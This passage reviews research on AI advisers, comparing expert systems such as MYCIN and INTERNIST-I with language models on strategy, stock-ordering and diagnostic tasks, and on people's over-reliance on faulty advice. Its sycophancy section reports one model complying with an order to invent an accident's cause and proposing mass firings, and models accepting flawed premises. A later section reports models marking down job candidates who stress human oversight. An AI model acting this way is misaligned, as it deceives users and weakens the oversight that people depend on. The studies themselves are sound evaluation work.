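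Almost any future would fit one of these endings, and Senator doesn't estimate how likely each one is. He also repeats the 95% claim without examining it, which weakens his evidence that the present boom resembles the earlier one.

Money and attention can rise or fall independently of how useful individual systems are. The leading American vendors of expert-system software all lost money in 1987 and 1988, according to Johnson and colleagues, just as many banks were starting to use their first systems. Users grew steadily more confident over the same period, according to the 1990 newsletter. An investment crash therefore need not mean that advisory systems have stopped helping, and a boom that transforms the economy could still leave many abandoned projects.

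### Expert systems as a reference class

A reference class is a group of past cases similar enough to a new one that their success rate can serve as a first estimate. If Gill's systems are the right reference class for language-model advisers, the first estimate is that about a third of the advisers in use in 2026 will be thriving in 2031. Whether to use that estimate depends on whether expert systems were abandoned for reasons that also apply to language models.

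Language models can do far more than expert systems could. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that expert systems failed because if-then rules captured only the shallowest layer of expertise, and that language models capture much of the rest. This is a good reason not to expect language models to be brittle in the same way, and it is consistent with the problems with rules that made CabCon fail. It is much less relevant to Gill's result, because most of the systems he surveyed fell out of use without having failed technically.

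Adoption is also different. Johnson and colleagues concluded from the poor sales of $100 tools that expert systems were not a mass market and would not become an ordinary office tool like the word processor. People now bring chatbots to work without being asked, which suggests that user acceptance is no longer much of an obstacle for general assistants. It may still be an obstacle for advisers that a company builds for its staff. Respondents in the 2025 interviews rated unwillingness to adopt new tools as the most common barrier to expanding such projects.

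Investment is also far larger. Senator puts spending on expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985 and corporate investment in AI at over $252 billion in 2024. Because the second figure covers all AI and prices have roughly tripled since 1985, the real increase is at most about eightyfold. This money pays for much of the upkeep that Digital had to do for itself, but it also makes customers more dependent on their suppliers. In the 1980s, a company could often keep running its own rules after its software vendor went bankrupt, but an adviser built on a rented model stops working if the supplier shuts down, unless the company can move it to another model.

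The expert-system record is a poor guide to general chatbots, because people choose those for themselves and use them for many tasks. It is a better guide to an adviser that a company builds for one task, connects to its own records and relies on a few people to maintain. A reasonable first guess is that a third of such advisers will survive five years. That estimate should be higher if models have become easier to replace, and lower if nobody has a budget for checking the advice. Some of the old reasons for dropping systems will remain however good the models get. Nokia, for example, dropped its exchange-configuration program because the company was selling fewer exchanges.

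## Tests of the advice itself

An organisation can keep a bad adviser for years and drop a good one, so an adviser's survival is weak evidence about the quality of its advice. A direct test needs a set of cases and some way of deciding which answers are right. In medicine, a laboratory culture or an autopsy can often settle what was wrong with a patient, and the most careful tests of expert systems come from hospitals. Management problems rarely have answers that can be checked this way, so each test of language models on them has had to use a substitute.

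### MYCIN and its judges

MYCIN's builders first tested it on blood infections. The result was hard to interpret because the specialists who graded its advice knew it came from a program and disagreed with each other about the best treatment. In the next test, on meningitis, Yu, Fagan and colleagues hid the source of every answer from the graders (*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, 1979).

A physician who did not know MYCIN's rules for meningitis picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. They had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, with at most three viral cases. MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a hospital resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from a written summary of each case. The treatment the patient had actually received brought the total to ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists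 from other institutions then wrote their own prescription for each patient and marked the ten as acceptable or not, without knowing that one came from a computer.

The judges accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions, a higher share than for any person. The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5% and ranged from 42.5% to 62.5%, and the student got 30%. MYCIN's prescriptions always covered the organism responsible if it was treatable. Five of the people missed it at least once, most often in a case of tuberculous meningitis.

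These scores look low for specialists because the judges disagreed among themselves. For one patient, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone. Four judges had prescribed the same, and the other four rejected it because they would have added another drug until the laboratory identified the organism. A score of 65% may be close to the highest possible.

MYCIN beat the best faculty member by two ratings out of 80. Most of the judges accepted its prescription in seven of the ten cases, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. The test is good evidence that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists did, but weak evidence that it did better.

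All ten patients had infectious meningitis, which MYCIN's rules covered, so the test could not have caught a failure like the one in McCarthy's cholera example, where the rules did not cover the danger. A doctor had also already examined each patient and chosen which facts to record. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that they had not yet studied whether physicians would accept the program or patients would benefit from it.

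### Diseases that the program did not contain

INTERNIST-I, a University of Pittsburgh program, was designed to cover all of internal medicine. Its knowledge base described over 500 diseases and had taken 15 person-years to build. The program gave each disease points for the findings it would explain, and subtracted points for findings it left unexplained and for expected findings that were absent. It gave the leading disease as the diagnosis if that disease had no close rival or beat its nearest rival by at least 90 points.

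*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports a test of the program on difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. In each case, an invited expert discusses a patient before a pathologist reveals the diagnosis. The researchers excluded 23 of 42 cases because the program's knowledge base lacked at least one of the main diagnoses. The remaining 19 cases contained 43 main diagnoses.

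| | INTERNIST-I | Hospital's doctors | Invited experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main diagnoses found, of 43 | 25 | 28 | 35 |
| Firm diagnoses that were right | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Firm diagnoses that were wrong | 5 | 8 | 11 |

When INTERNIST-I gave a definite diagnosis, it was right about as often as the two groups of doctors were (77% against 74% and 73%). But it gave definite diagnoses less often and missed more of the correct ones.

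Miller and colleagues discarded the 23 cases because a program can't name a disease missing from its knowledge base. That is reasonable for testing its reasoning, but a doctor can't screen out such cases, because the doctor doesn't yet know the diagnosis. The researchers estimated that the knowledge base held 70% to 75% of the main diagnoses in internal medicine. If the program had also found 58% of the diagnoses it covered in the discarded cases, its overall rate would have been about 42% (0.58 × 0.725). The doctors' rate would probably have stayed near 65%, since the missing diseases were neither rarer nor more complex than the others.

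The scoring method may have made matters worse for patients whose disease was missing from the knowledge base. INTERNIST-I considered only the leading disease's margin over its rivals, not how well that disease explained the patient's illness. With the true disease missing, a wrong diagnosis had one fewer rival and could more easily lead by 90 points. The program could therefore have been most decisive about patients it had no chance of diagnosing, and the selection of cases excluded every patient who would have shown whether this happened.

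INTERNIST-I also made mistakes on diseases that were in its knowledge base. Its most common error, made six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case it attributed a patient's low potassium to a brain disorder caused by liver failure. Low potassium helps bring on that disorder, so the program should have looked for another cause of the low potassium. Miller and colleagues concluded that INTERNIST-I was not reliable enough for clinical use.

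By the 1990s companies were selling diagnostic programs of this kind. For *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (1994), ten expert clinicians wrote up 105 difficult cases from real patients, and researchers entered them into DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR. The programs' lists contained the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases. Only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses on an average list were relevant, so at least 12 of every 20 suggestions were typically irrelevant. *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* reports that the correct diagnosis was among the first five or ten suggestions only about 35% to 45% of the time. Kassirer (1994), in *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, an editorial in the same issue, gave the programs a C.

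The lists still had some value, because each program suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts found relevant but had not thought of. To benefit, a doctor had to recognise those two among the rest, and Lehner's calculations showed how much that ability matters. The 1994 test measured only the lists, not what doctors did with them.

### An expert system and two language models

*Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared DXplain, which is still running, with ChatGPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult cases. Doctors at three medical centres had written the cases more than 20 years earlier and apparently never published them, so the language models are unlikely to have been trained on them. Each system produced a ranked list of 25 diagnoses for each case. With laboratory results included, DXplain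 listed the right diagnosis in 26 cases, ChatGPT in 23 and Gemini in 21.

Differences of this size could easily be due to chance, and the researchers work in the laboratory that built DXplain. The language models also date from March 2024, and a rerun with current ones would very probably favour the language models. But an expert system begun in the 1980s, whose knowledge of its domain people had maintained for four decades, was still competitive with them in 2024.

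DXplain needed much more help with the input than the language models, which read the case notes as written. For DXplain, six doctors marked the findings in the notes, and two of the researchers translated these into the program's vocabulary.

The researchers could explain why DXplain failed. Its profile of one disease lacked a finding that the patient had. Its profile of aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, treated three weeks of chest pain as too strong a sign against the diagnosis. An editor can correct either entry. All 36 diagnoses were in DXplain's knowledge base, so this test also doesn't measure how the program performs on diseases that its knowledge base lacks.

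The two kinds of system tended to miss different cases. Across all the ways of entering the data, DXplain missed nine diagnoses, but six of those appeared on the list of at least one language model. Together the three systems missed three of the 36 diagnoses, though a doctor using all three would have had to read up to 75 suggestions per patient.

### Seven strategic choices

No test comparable to an autopsy can establish whether a company should have cut its prices, so Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, looked for consistent leanings in the models' answers. They gave seven models seven choices, each between two strategies, and asked each question 50 times. One choice was between differentiation (selling something distinctive at a higher price) and commoditization (selling a standard product as cheaply as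 possible). Another was between augmentation (using technology to help employees) and automation (using it to replace them). The other five were long-term or short-term results, collaboration or competition, radical or incremental innovation, decentralised or centralised control, and exploring new markets or exploiting existing ones.

Almost all the models chose differentiation, augmentation and the long term nearly every time. They differed clearly only on whether to explore or exploit. Romasanta and colleagues call such advice "trendslop", meaning fashionable ideas in place of reasoning about the company. They blame training text in which articles praising differentiation far outnumber accounts of firms that succeeded through cheap supply chains. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

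The researchers then tested ChatGPT in over 15,000 trials, changing the prompt by giving the model a manager's role, asking for pros and cons, promising a reward or reversing the order of the options. None of these changes moved the share of answers favouring differentiation or augmentation by as much as 2%. Answers on the other five choices moved by 22% on average, mostly because of the order of the options. Reversing the order cut the usual answer by 19%. In another 15,000 or more trials, the researchers described the company, sometimes in detail, as a bank, a technology start-up, a healthcare provider or a nonprofit. This moved the answers by an average of 11%, sometimes towards the usual preference and sometimes away from it.

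The effect of order is the most damaging of these results, because the order of the options carries no information about the company. A manager who asks "Should we compete or collaborate?" and a colleague who asks "Should we collaborate or compete?" could get different recommendations.

The preferences themselves are harder to judge. Romasanta and colleagues expected an unbiased model to choose each option about half the time, but the options need not be equally good. Only one firm in a market can have the lowest costs, so differentiation may well be the better bet for a firm the adviser knows nothing about. A good consultant who had to pick one word might also pick differentiation nearly every time. No consultants or managers answered the same questions, so the experiment can't show whether people follow fashion any less. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge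 of workplace consultants everywhere*, discusses the study alongside the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington's complaint that human consultants sell an impression of value and little else.

The same objection applies to the 11%. The descriptions covered different kinds of company, but nobody had established that the best strategy differed between them. If most of these companies should have differentiated, a small shift was correct.

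The forced choice is also artificial. When ChatGPT could answer freely, it often recommended both options. Romasanta and colleagues call this the "hybrid trap", because a firm that tries to be both cheapest and most distinctive may end up as neither. That warning is fair for the choice between low prices and distinctive products, but many firms sensibly pursue radical and incremental innovation at the same time.

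A stronger test would use pairs of companies that need different advice. Suppose researchers write two descriptions of the timber wholesaler. In one, it owns a port terminal that lets it land timber more cheaply than any rival. In the other, it has no cost advantage, but its staff can cut timber to architects' drawings. If experienced strategists agree that the first firm should compete on price and the second should specialise, an adviser that uses the facts will give different answers. An adviser that always recommends specialising will be wrong about the first firm, though it would score well on an ordinary sample in which few firms should compete on price.

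### Ambiguous and flawed instructions

Researchers can also create a right answer by planting known flaws in the question. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, wrote 30 management scenarios, from product launches to staff schedules. Each scenario contained three of four kinds of ambiguity: vague terms, missing context, conflicting requirements and unclear wording. They gave four models definitions and examples of each kind and asked them to name the three present in each scenario.

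Gemini 2.5 Pro got 95.6% of the labels right, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 92.2%, GPT-5.1 87.8% and DeepSeek 3.2 Chat 83.3%. These scores make the models look better than they were, because naming any three of the four kinds of ambiguity at random would get 75% right on average. The task amounted to spotting the one kind that was absent. Gemini did this in 26 of the 30 scenarios, Claude in 23, GPT-5.1 in 19 and DeepSeek in 15, while guessing would succeed in seven or eight. All four models did better than chance, but they were told that each scenario contained three ambiguities, which a manager wouldn't tell them. The test doesn't show whether the models would have stopped to ask without being told to look.

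Management experts then answered Gemini's questions about the ambiguities, and Gemini advised on both the original and the clarified tasks. Claude scored the answers from 1 to 5. The score for respecting the task's constraints rose from 3.15 to 4.53 once the experts had resolved all the ambiguities. The score for how ready the advice was to carry out did not depend on the ambiguity, so a manager could not have told from how practical a plan sounded whether the model had understood the task.

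In one scenario, a company's AI companion was making some users emotionally dependent. Gemini recommended limits and warnings for users both before and after the clarification. The first time, it supported this with the "likely outcomes" of an upcoming safety summit, although the task gave no hint of what the summit would decide. The recommendation may have been right, but part of the original justification was a guess.

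To check Claude's marking, 16 practising managers marked ten of the answers. They barely agreed with one another. The average correlation between two managers was 0.158 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), partly because they gave nearly everything high marks, which left little variation to agree on. Claude's marks correlated at 0.715 with the managers' average. The two figures are not directly comparable, because an average of 16 people is steadier than any one person's marks, but a rough calculation suggests that a typical manager would correlate at only about 0.34 with the average of the other 15. Claude therefore reflected the group's view better than most of its members did. MYCIN's judges also disagreed, but in that case the laboratory eventually identified the organism, whereas nothing comparable shows whether the managers' average was right.

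The researchers also planted errors in the manager's instructions to test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view or flawed premise.

- One task defined broad adoption of a global product as 100 users in the first month. Claude objected, and the other three models accepted the definition.
- Another told the company to convert half its bottle customers to tubes while keeping bottle sales at their current level. Claude and Gemini objected, GPT-5.1 noted the problem but tried to comply, and DeepSeek complied.
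- The third told the model to invent a cause for an accident to meet a customer's deadline. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.1 refused, but DeepSeek complied and proposed firing the entire night shift.

The ranking of the models depends on a single scenario for each type of error, so three other scenarios might have produced a different ranking. The order about bottles isn't strictly impossible, since the company could replace its lost bottle customers with new ones. GPT-5.1's attempt to reinterpret the order may therefore have been sensible.

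Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, planted flaws on a larger scale. They generated 154 business proposals in matched versions, one sound and one with a fatal flaw that a reader could verify from the text, such as inconsistent arithmetic or a breach of regulations. Simulated boards made up entirely of copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o voted on them. Boards whose instructions didn't mention AI approved 51% of the flawed proposals, boards told to trust AI approved 87%, and boards told to insist on verification and human oversight approved 15%. All three kinds of board approved at least 97% of the sound proposals.

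The sceptical instructions removed most of the errors without losing good proposals, a much larger effect than rewording had on ChatGPT's strategic preferences. One possible reason is that a careful reader could find the flaws in the text, whereas even a careful model could not work out which strategy suits an unspecified bank. A language model wrote the proposals, and flaws in real ones may be harder to find.

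### Ordering stock

Some business problems have a best answer that we can calculate. In the newsvendor problem, a shop orders stock before it knows the demand and throws away whatever it doesn't sell. If each unit costs c and sells for p, the best order is the quantity that covers demand with probability (p − c)/p. If a unit costs 9 francs and sells for 12, and demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300, that probability is 3/12 and the best order is 75. If the cost is 3 francs instead, the probability is 9/12 and the best order is 225.

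People tend to order too close to the average demand of 150. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) had three models play 15 rounds, with feedback after each, and compared their orders with those of people in an earlier experiment. The table gives the orders for the 9-franc product. The last column, calculated for this comparison, shows the average profit per round that each order would earn.

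| | Average order | Expected profit (francs) |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 75 | 114 |
| People | 134 | 45 |
| LLaMA-8B | 158 | −24 |
| GPT-4o | 169 | −60 |
| GPT-4 | 175 | −85 |

Any order much above 150 loses money on average, so all three models would have done better to order nothing. The same tendency did little harm with the high-margin 3-franc product, where GPT-4 ordered 182 instead of 225, which reduces expected profit by about 4%. The model's advice would have looked excellent in an evaluation that used only that product.

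Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4o came close to the best orders only when demand was skewed, with many low values and a few high ones. They also report that the errors persisted when the prompt included the formula, and conclude that the models' architecture is responsible. They tested two large models from 2023 and 2024 and one small model, which is a narrow basis for a claim about architecture. Current frontier models can derive the formula themselves and write a program to apply it, so they should no longer make this mistake when they have time to reason. A spreadsheet or a three-line rule would also have ordered 75 units every time.

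Models may make these errors because they copy what people do. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that people preferred one of two currencies of equal value, and the models then preferred it too, though less strongly when the preference cost them more. In another experiment, the models read summaries of research on loss aversion, people's tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The stronger the loss aversion a summary reported, the more loss-averse the models' choices became, even though the text described it as a bias. Similarly, an adviser that retrieves a company's report on how its managers misjudged an earlier acquisition could conceivably become more likely to make the same misjudgement.

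### Running a car company

Researchers at the University of Cambridge's business school judged strategies by their results in a simulated market. According to heise online's *AI as boss*, 344 people, made up of students at Asian universities and managers at a South Asian bank, each ran a virtual car company, and so did GPT-4o. The simulation used data on the American car industry and offered over 500,000 combinations of decisions in each round. Players had to increase the company's market value and avoid dismissal by a virtual board for as long as possible. The researchers compared GPT-4o with the two best students and the two best managers.

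GPT-4o did better than the students and managers on almost every measure, including product design and cost control, but the board dismissed it sooner than the students. After some early successes, it pursued growth and profit relentlessly and could not cope when a pandemic cut demand. The best students had grown more cautiously and kept room to adapt. The managers made the same mistake as GPT-4o and also lost their jobs sooner than the students.

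GPT-4o's lead on the ordinary measures is impressive because it was compared with the best four of 344 people. Its failure did not come from ignorance. Its training text contained a great deal about Covid-19, and it could surely have explained how a pandemic affects car sales, but it did not keep a reserve.

Romasanta and colleagues found that nearly all models favour the long term when asked to choose, but GPT-4o maximised short-term results when it ran a company in the simulation. The models and tasks were different, so the findings don't contradict each other, but a model's answer to a general question about strategy may not predict the advice it gives on a particular decision.

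### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the strategy, sycophancy or car-company tests on models from the second half of 2026. The closest thing to a repeat covers only one fashion, AI. *LLM Nepotism* also compared versions of the same résumé that differed only in the candidate's attitude to AI. All seven models marked down candidates who stressed verification and human oversight. In about 81% of comparisons, Claude 4.5 Sonnet preferred the version that did not mention AI.

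*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar leaning in answers to open questions, such as a request for the five best long-term investments. Its eleven models include GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all released between May and July 2026. The questions didn't make the models choose between two options, so a forced choice can't explain the leaning. But the researchers ran the commercial models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, while a manager with a serious question would normally leave it on.

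Current models are much better than those in most of these experiments at tasks with checkable answers. They should be able to calculate the best stock order, find inconsistent arithmetic in a proposal and notice that 100 users is not broad adoption. The preference for fashionable strategies is less likely to have disappeared. A model can correct an arithmetic error by reasoning, but choosing between two strategies for a thinly described company requires facts missing from the question, and even a more capable model has to fill the gap with general knowledge.

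### Beyond what the adviser knows

Expert systems and language models both do badly in cases they don't cover, but their failures look different. A rule system may return nothing, as the wholesaler's program did for the firm with two years of trading. It may also, like INTERNIST-I, return the best of the answers it has, even if none is right.

A language model will produce an answer about any company. Suppose the wholesaler asks whether to open a yard in a port town. The decision depends on the town's only sawmill, which is about to close, but nobody has mentioned this. A rule system built for credit has no rule for the question. The language model recommends leasing a small site, working with a local partner and reviewing the results after a year. It might have given much the same advice to a chain of bakeries, but the advice looks tailored because it mentions the wholesaler's 40 employees,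 its sales to small joinery firms and its strict credit policy. These details are correct, since they came from the wholesaler's own files.

Generic advice is often good, because most companies are fairly typical. It harms the unusual company, which gets a recommendation that suits the average one but is presented as tailored to it. This is a form of brittleness, but without the sudden failures that made expert systems' mistakes obvious, at least to specialists. Any doctor would notice that MYCIN had omitted fluids for a cholera patient, but hardly anybody would question a plan for a trial year with a local partner, even if it didn't suit the company.

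A manager can check for this by changing the facts. If the wholesaler swaps its details for those of a very different firm and gets the same recommendation, the details weren't affecting the advice. Reversing the order of the options tests whether the recommendation is stable. Romasanta and colleagues suggest asking for the strongest case for the unfashionable option. This is useful for finding arguments, but a model can make a strong case for almost anything. These checks take a few minutes each, but none would reveal that the sawmill is closing, because that fact is missing from every version of the question.

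## Laboratory experiments on people who receive advice

Managers can expose bad advice by swapping the facts in a question or reversing the order of the options, but only if they make the effort. Most of the tests described so far graded only the advice. Other researchers have studied the users by giving people an adviser that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it, overrule it or don't use it.

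### Faulty expert systems

In *True and False Dependence on Technology*, Will (1991) had expert and novice engineers work with a deliberately faulty expert system. The engineers, even the experts, were confident in wrong answers.

Dijkstra (1999), in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, found that 36 of 71 people agreed with an expert system's incorrect advice every time. These 36 reported less mental effort than the others, judged the cases easier and scored lower on recall questions. Dijkstra explained this with the elaboration likelihood model, a theory that people either weigh a message's arguments or take a shortcut, such as trusting its source. On this account, the 36 hardly studied the advice.

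The experiment can't prove that skimming caused the agreement, because people's own answers determined which group they were in. Someone who found the advice plausible at first sight would also have had less reason to study it. The other 35 weren't necessarily sceptics, because a single disagreement put a person in that group. But the recall scores support Dijkstra's explanation, since they measure attention without relying on people's own reports.

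An earlier experiment suggests why people might trust a machine in this way. Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998), in *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, found that 84 participants considered expert systems more objective and rational than human advisers who gave the same arguments. Participants also thought a problem was easier when the advice was labelled as an expert system's and written as if-then rules. People may hold these opinions without acting on them, but someone who thinks the source is objective and the problem easy has little reason to check the answer.

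### Novices, experts and a business game

Arnold and Sutton, two accounting researchers, began work on a "theory of technology dominance" in 1998. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) recall that it grew out of concern about the unintended consequences of knowledge-based systems, the family of programs that includes expert systems. In the theory, the main risk arises when a program has much more expertise than its user and the user can't judge its recommendations.

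Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2004), in *Impact of intelligent decision aids on expert and novice decision-makers' judgments*, tested these aids on people with different levels of expertise. The aids made novices' decisions more biased and experts' decisions less biased. One of the main reasons companies bought expert systems was to let junior staff make decisions that had previously needed a specialist, but this result suggests that the specialist would have made better use of the program.

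*An analysis of users' reactions to an expert advisory system* (Duan, Edwards and Robins, 1995) reports two experiments with ADGAME, an expert system that advised players of a competitive business game. Players were reluctant to use it when they had a choice, especially the "worst" potential users, who presumably had the most to gain. Players doubted that ADGAME would help them learn or make them more confident. The only benefit they expected was saving time. ADGAME didn't save them time, but it appeared to improve their decisions.

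### Consultants with GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest modern equivalent in management, an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first completed a task alone. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with the April 2023 version of GPT-4, or with the same model and a short introduction to writing prompts.

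About half the consultants worked through 18 tasks on developing and selling a new shoe. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 was good at these tasks. Consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12% more of the tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced answers that graders scored about 32% higher. Those who had done worst on the first task gained the most.

The other 373 consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers had revised this task until GPT-4 got it wrong when given all the materials.

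| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the argument (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

This is over-reliance in the strict sense, because the group without AI shows that most consultants could have found the right answer. The introduction to prompting seems to have made things worse, though the gap between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance.

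The last row is the most worrying. Graders who didn't know which brand was correct rated how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. Wrong recommendations averaged 5.3 when written without AI and roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points more when written with GPT-4. That put them around 7, while correct recommendations written without GPT-4 averaged just under 6. A chief executive who read one of each might well have chosen the wrong brand.

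The experiment shows how much harm relying on GPT-4 can do when it is wrong, but not how often it is wrong, because the researchers used a single task and designed it so that GPT-4 would fail. A current model would very probably notice the details in the interviews, but it would still have trouble with a detail that nobody had written down.

### A forecast of Nvidia's share price

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment with about 300 managers and executives. Each participant saw a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price a month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to discuss the question in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to each other. Everyone then made a second forecast.

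*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that executives who used ChatGPT raised their stock price forecasts by an average of $5.11, while those in discussion groups lowered theirs by $2.20. At the end of the month, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts were less accurate than their first, while the discussion groups' were more accurate. The ChatGPT users also became more likely to give prices with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

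All the participants forecast Nvidia's share price, so the result for accuracy depends heavily on how that price happened to move. If it had soared, the more optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate. The experiment is good evidence that ChatGPT made managers more optimistic, but much weaker evidence that it makes forecasts worse in general.

Separate evidence suggests that the same error may occur elsewhere. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models extend recent trends too far, although the returns on individual shares tend to reverse. The models' forecasts were also too optimistic, and the ranges they gave were too narrow. A manager who asks a language model about a rising share will probably be told that it will keep rising.

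The comparison also doesn't show what caused the harm. No participant used ChatGPT and then discussed its answer with colleagues, as a sensible board would, and the version of ChatGPT in the experiment had no current market data.

### Errors planted in medical advice

Nobody seems to have run a randomised trial in which researchers plant errors in a language model's advice to managers, but there are such trials with doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one from 2025, with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

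The physicians who received only unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

The average understates the effect of a bad recommendation because only half the cases contained an error. If the other cases were unaffected, the fall on the flawed ones was about 28 points. If the physicians who didn't consult ChatGPT also lost nothing, the fall among those who did was about 40 points. Physicians evidently still relied too much on ChatGPT after twenty hours of training.

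The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether a flawed adviser is worse than none. Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, cite a 2003 experiment that partly addresses this question. Physicians read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, with a computer's help. Correct advice made them more accurate than when they worked alone, but when the advice was occasionally wrong, their accuracy fell far below their unaided level.

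### Errors the model made by itself

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested advice that included the model's naturally occurring mistakes. The researchers built CORA, an adviser that retrieves medical documents and cites them. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

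Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. But the counts that Chanda and colleagues report also make it possible to separate the decisions on which CORA was right from those on which it was wrong:

| | Decisions | Physicians right before seeing CORA's answer | Physicians right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |
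| All | 736 | 71% | 83% |

CORA's mistakes tended to fall on questions that the physicians also found hard. Errors that a researcher plants don't follow this pattern. In the trial in Pakistan, physicians who received sound advice chose the right diagnosis 90.5% of the time, so most of the planted errors probably hit cases that a competent doctor could have solved. Planted errors therefore have more chances to turn a right answer into a wrong one, and a trial that uses them will tend to exaggerate the harm done by each error.

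Experiments may also make errors easier to notice. CORA was wrong in one decision in eight, while the flawed recommendations in the trial were wrong in half of cases. Jussupow and colleagues summarise research showing that people often miss the occasional errors of a highly accurate system because they stop paying close attention. A manager whose adviser has been right for a month may therefore be less likely to examine its next recommendation than a physician who has just seen two absurd ones.

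Researchers in this field plant errors in the advice much more often than they study errors that arise naturally. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, describe how errors got into the advice in 18 experiments, and call the errors "naturalistic" in only one. They found few direct studies of AI advisers that organisations provide to their own customers or staff, so most of what is known comes from quizzes, searches and simulated advice.

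The physicians who used CORA were less accurate than CORA, which was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so they would have scored higher by accepting every answer. Lehner's calculations predict this for users who can't reliably tell good advice from bad. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open model that was already well behind the best models, so a stronger model would widen the gap between the physicians' accuracy and the model's.

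### Explanations

Many builders of expert systems hoped that a system's list of rules would let users catch its mistakes. Researchers have since run several experiments on whether a language model's explanations let users catch its mistakes.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each, with scans. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three forms, with its natural errors left in.

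| Form of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong.

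Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column gives this little support, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. Part of the gain must have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it had to reason step by step. A statistical adjustment for the correctness of the advice still favoured the reasoning, but the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases on which all three forms of advice were equally right or wrong. They point out that this restriction excludes the cases on which the advice made the most difference.

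The ranked list did worst. Radiologists mostly took the first item, even when it was wrong, although a list is the form closest to how doctors are supposed to think and might have encouraged them to consider other possibilities.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which the adviser was right in 75% of the trials. With one of the plainer displays, people followed 67.8% of the right advice and overruled 43.8% of the wrong advice. With a richer one, they followed 77.4% of the right advice but overruled only 35.4% of the wrong advice. The extra detail made people more willing to follow the advice, but no better at telling when they should.

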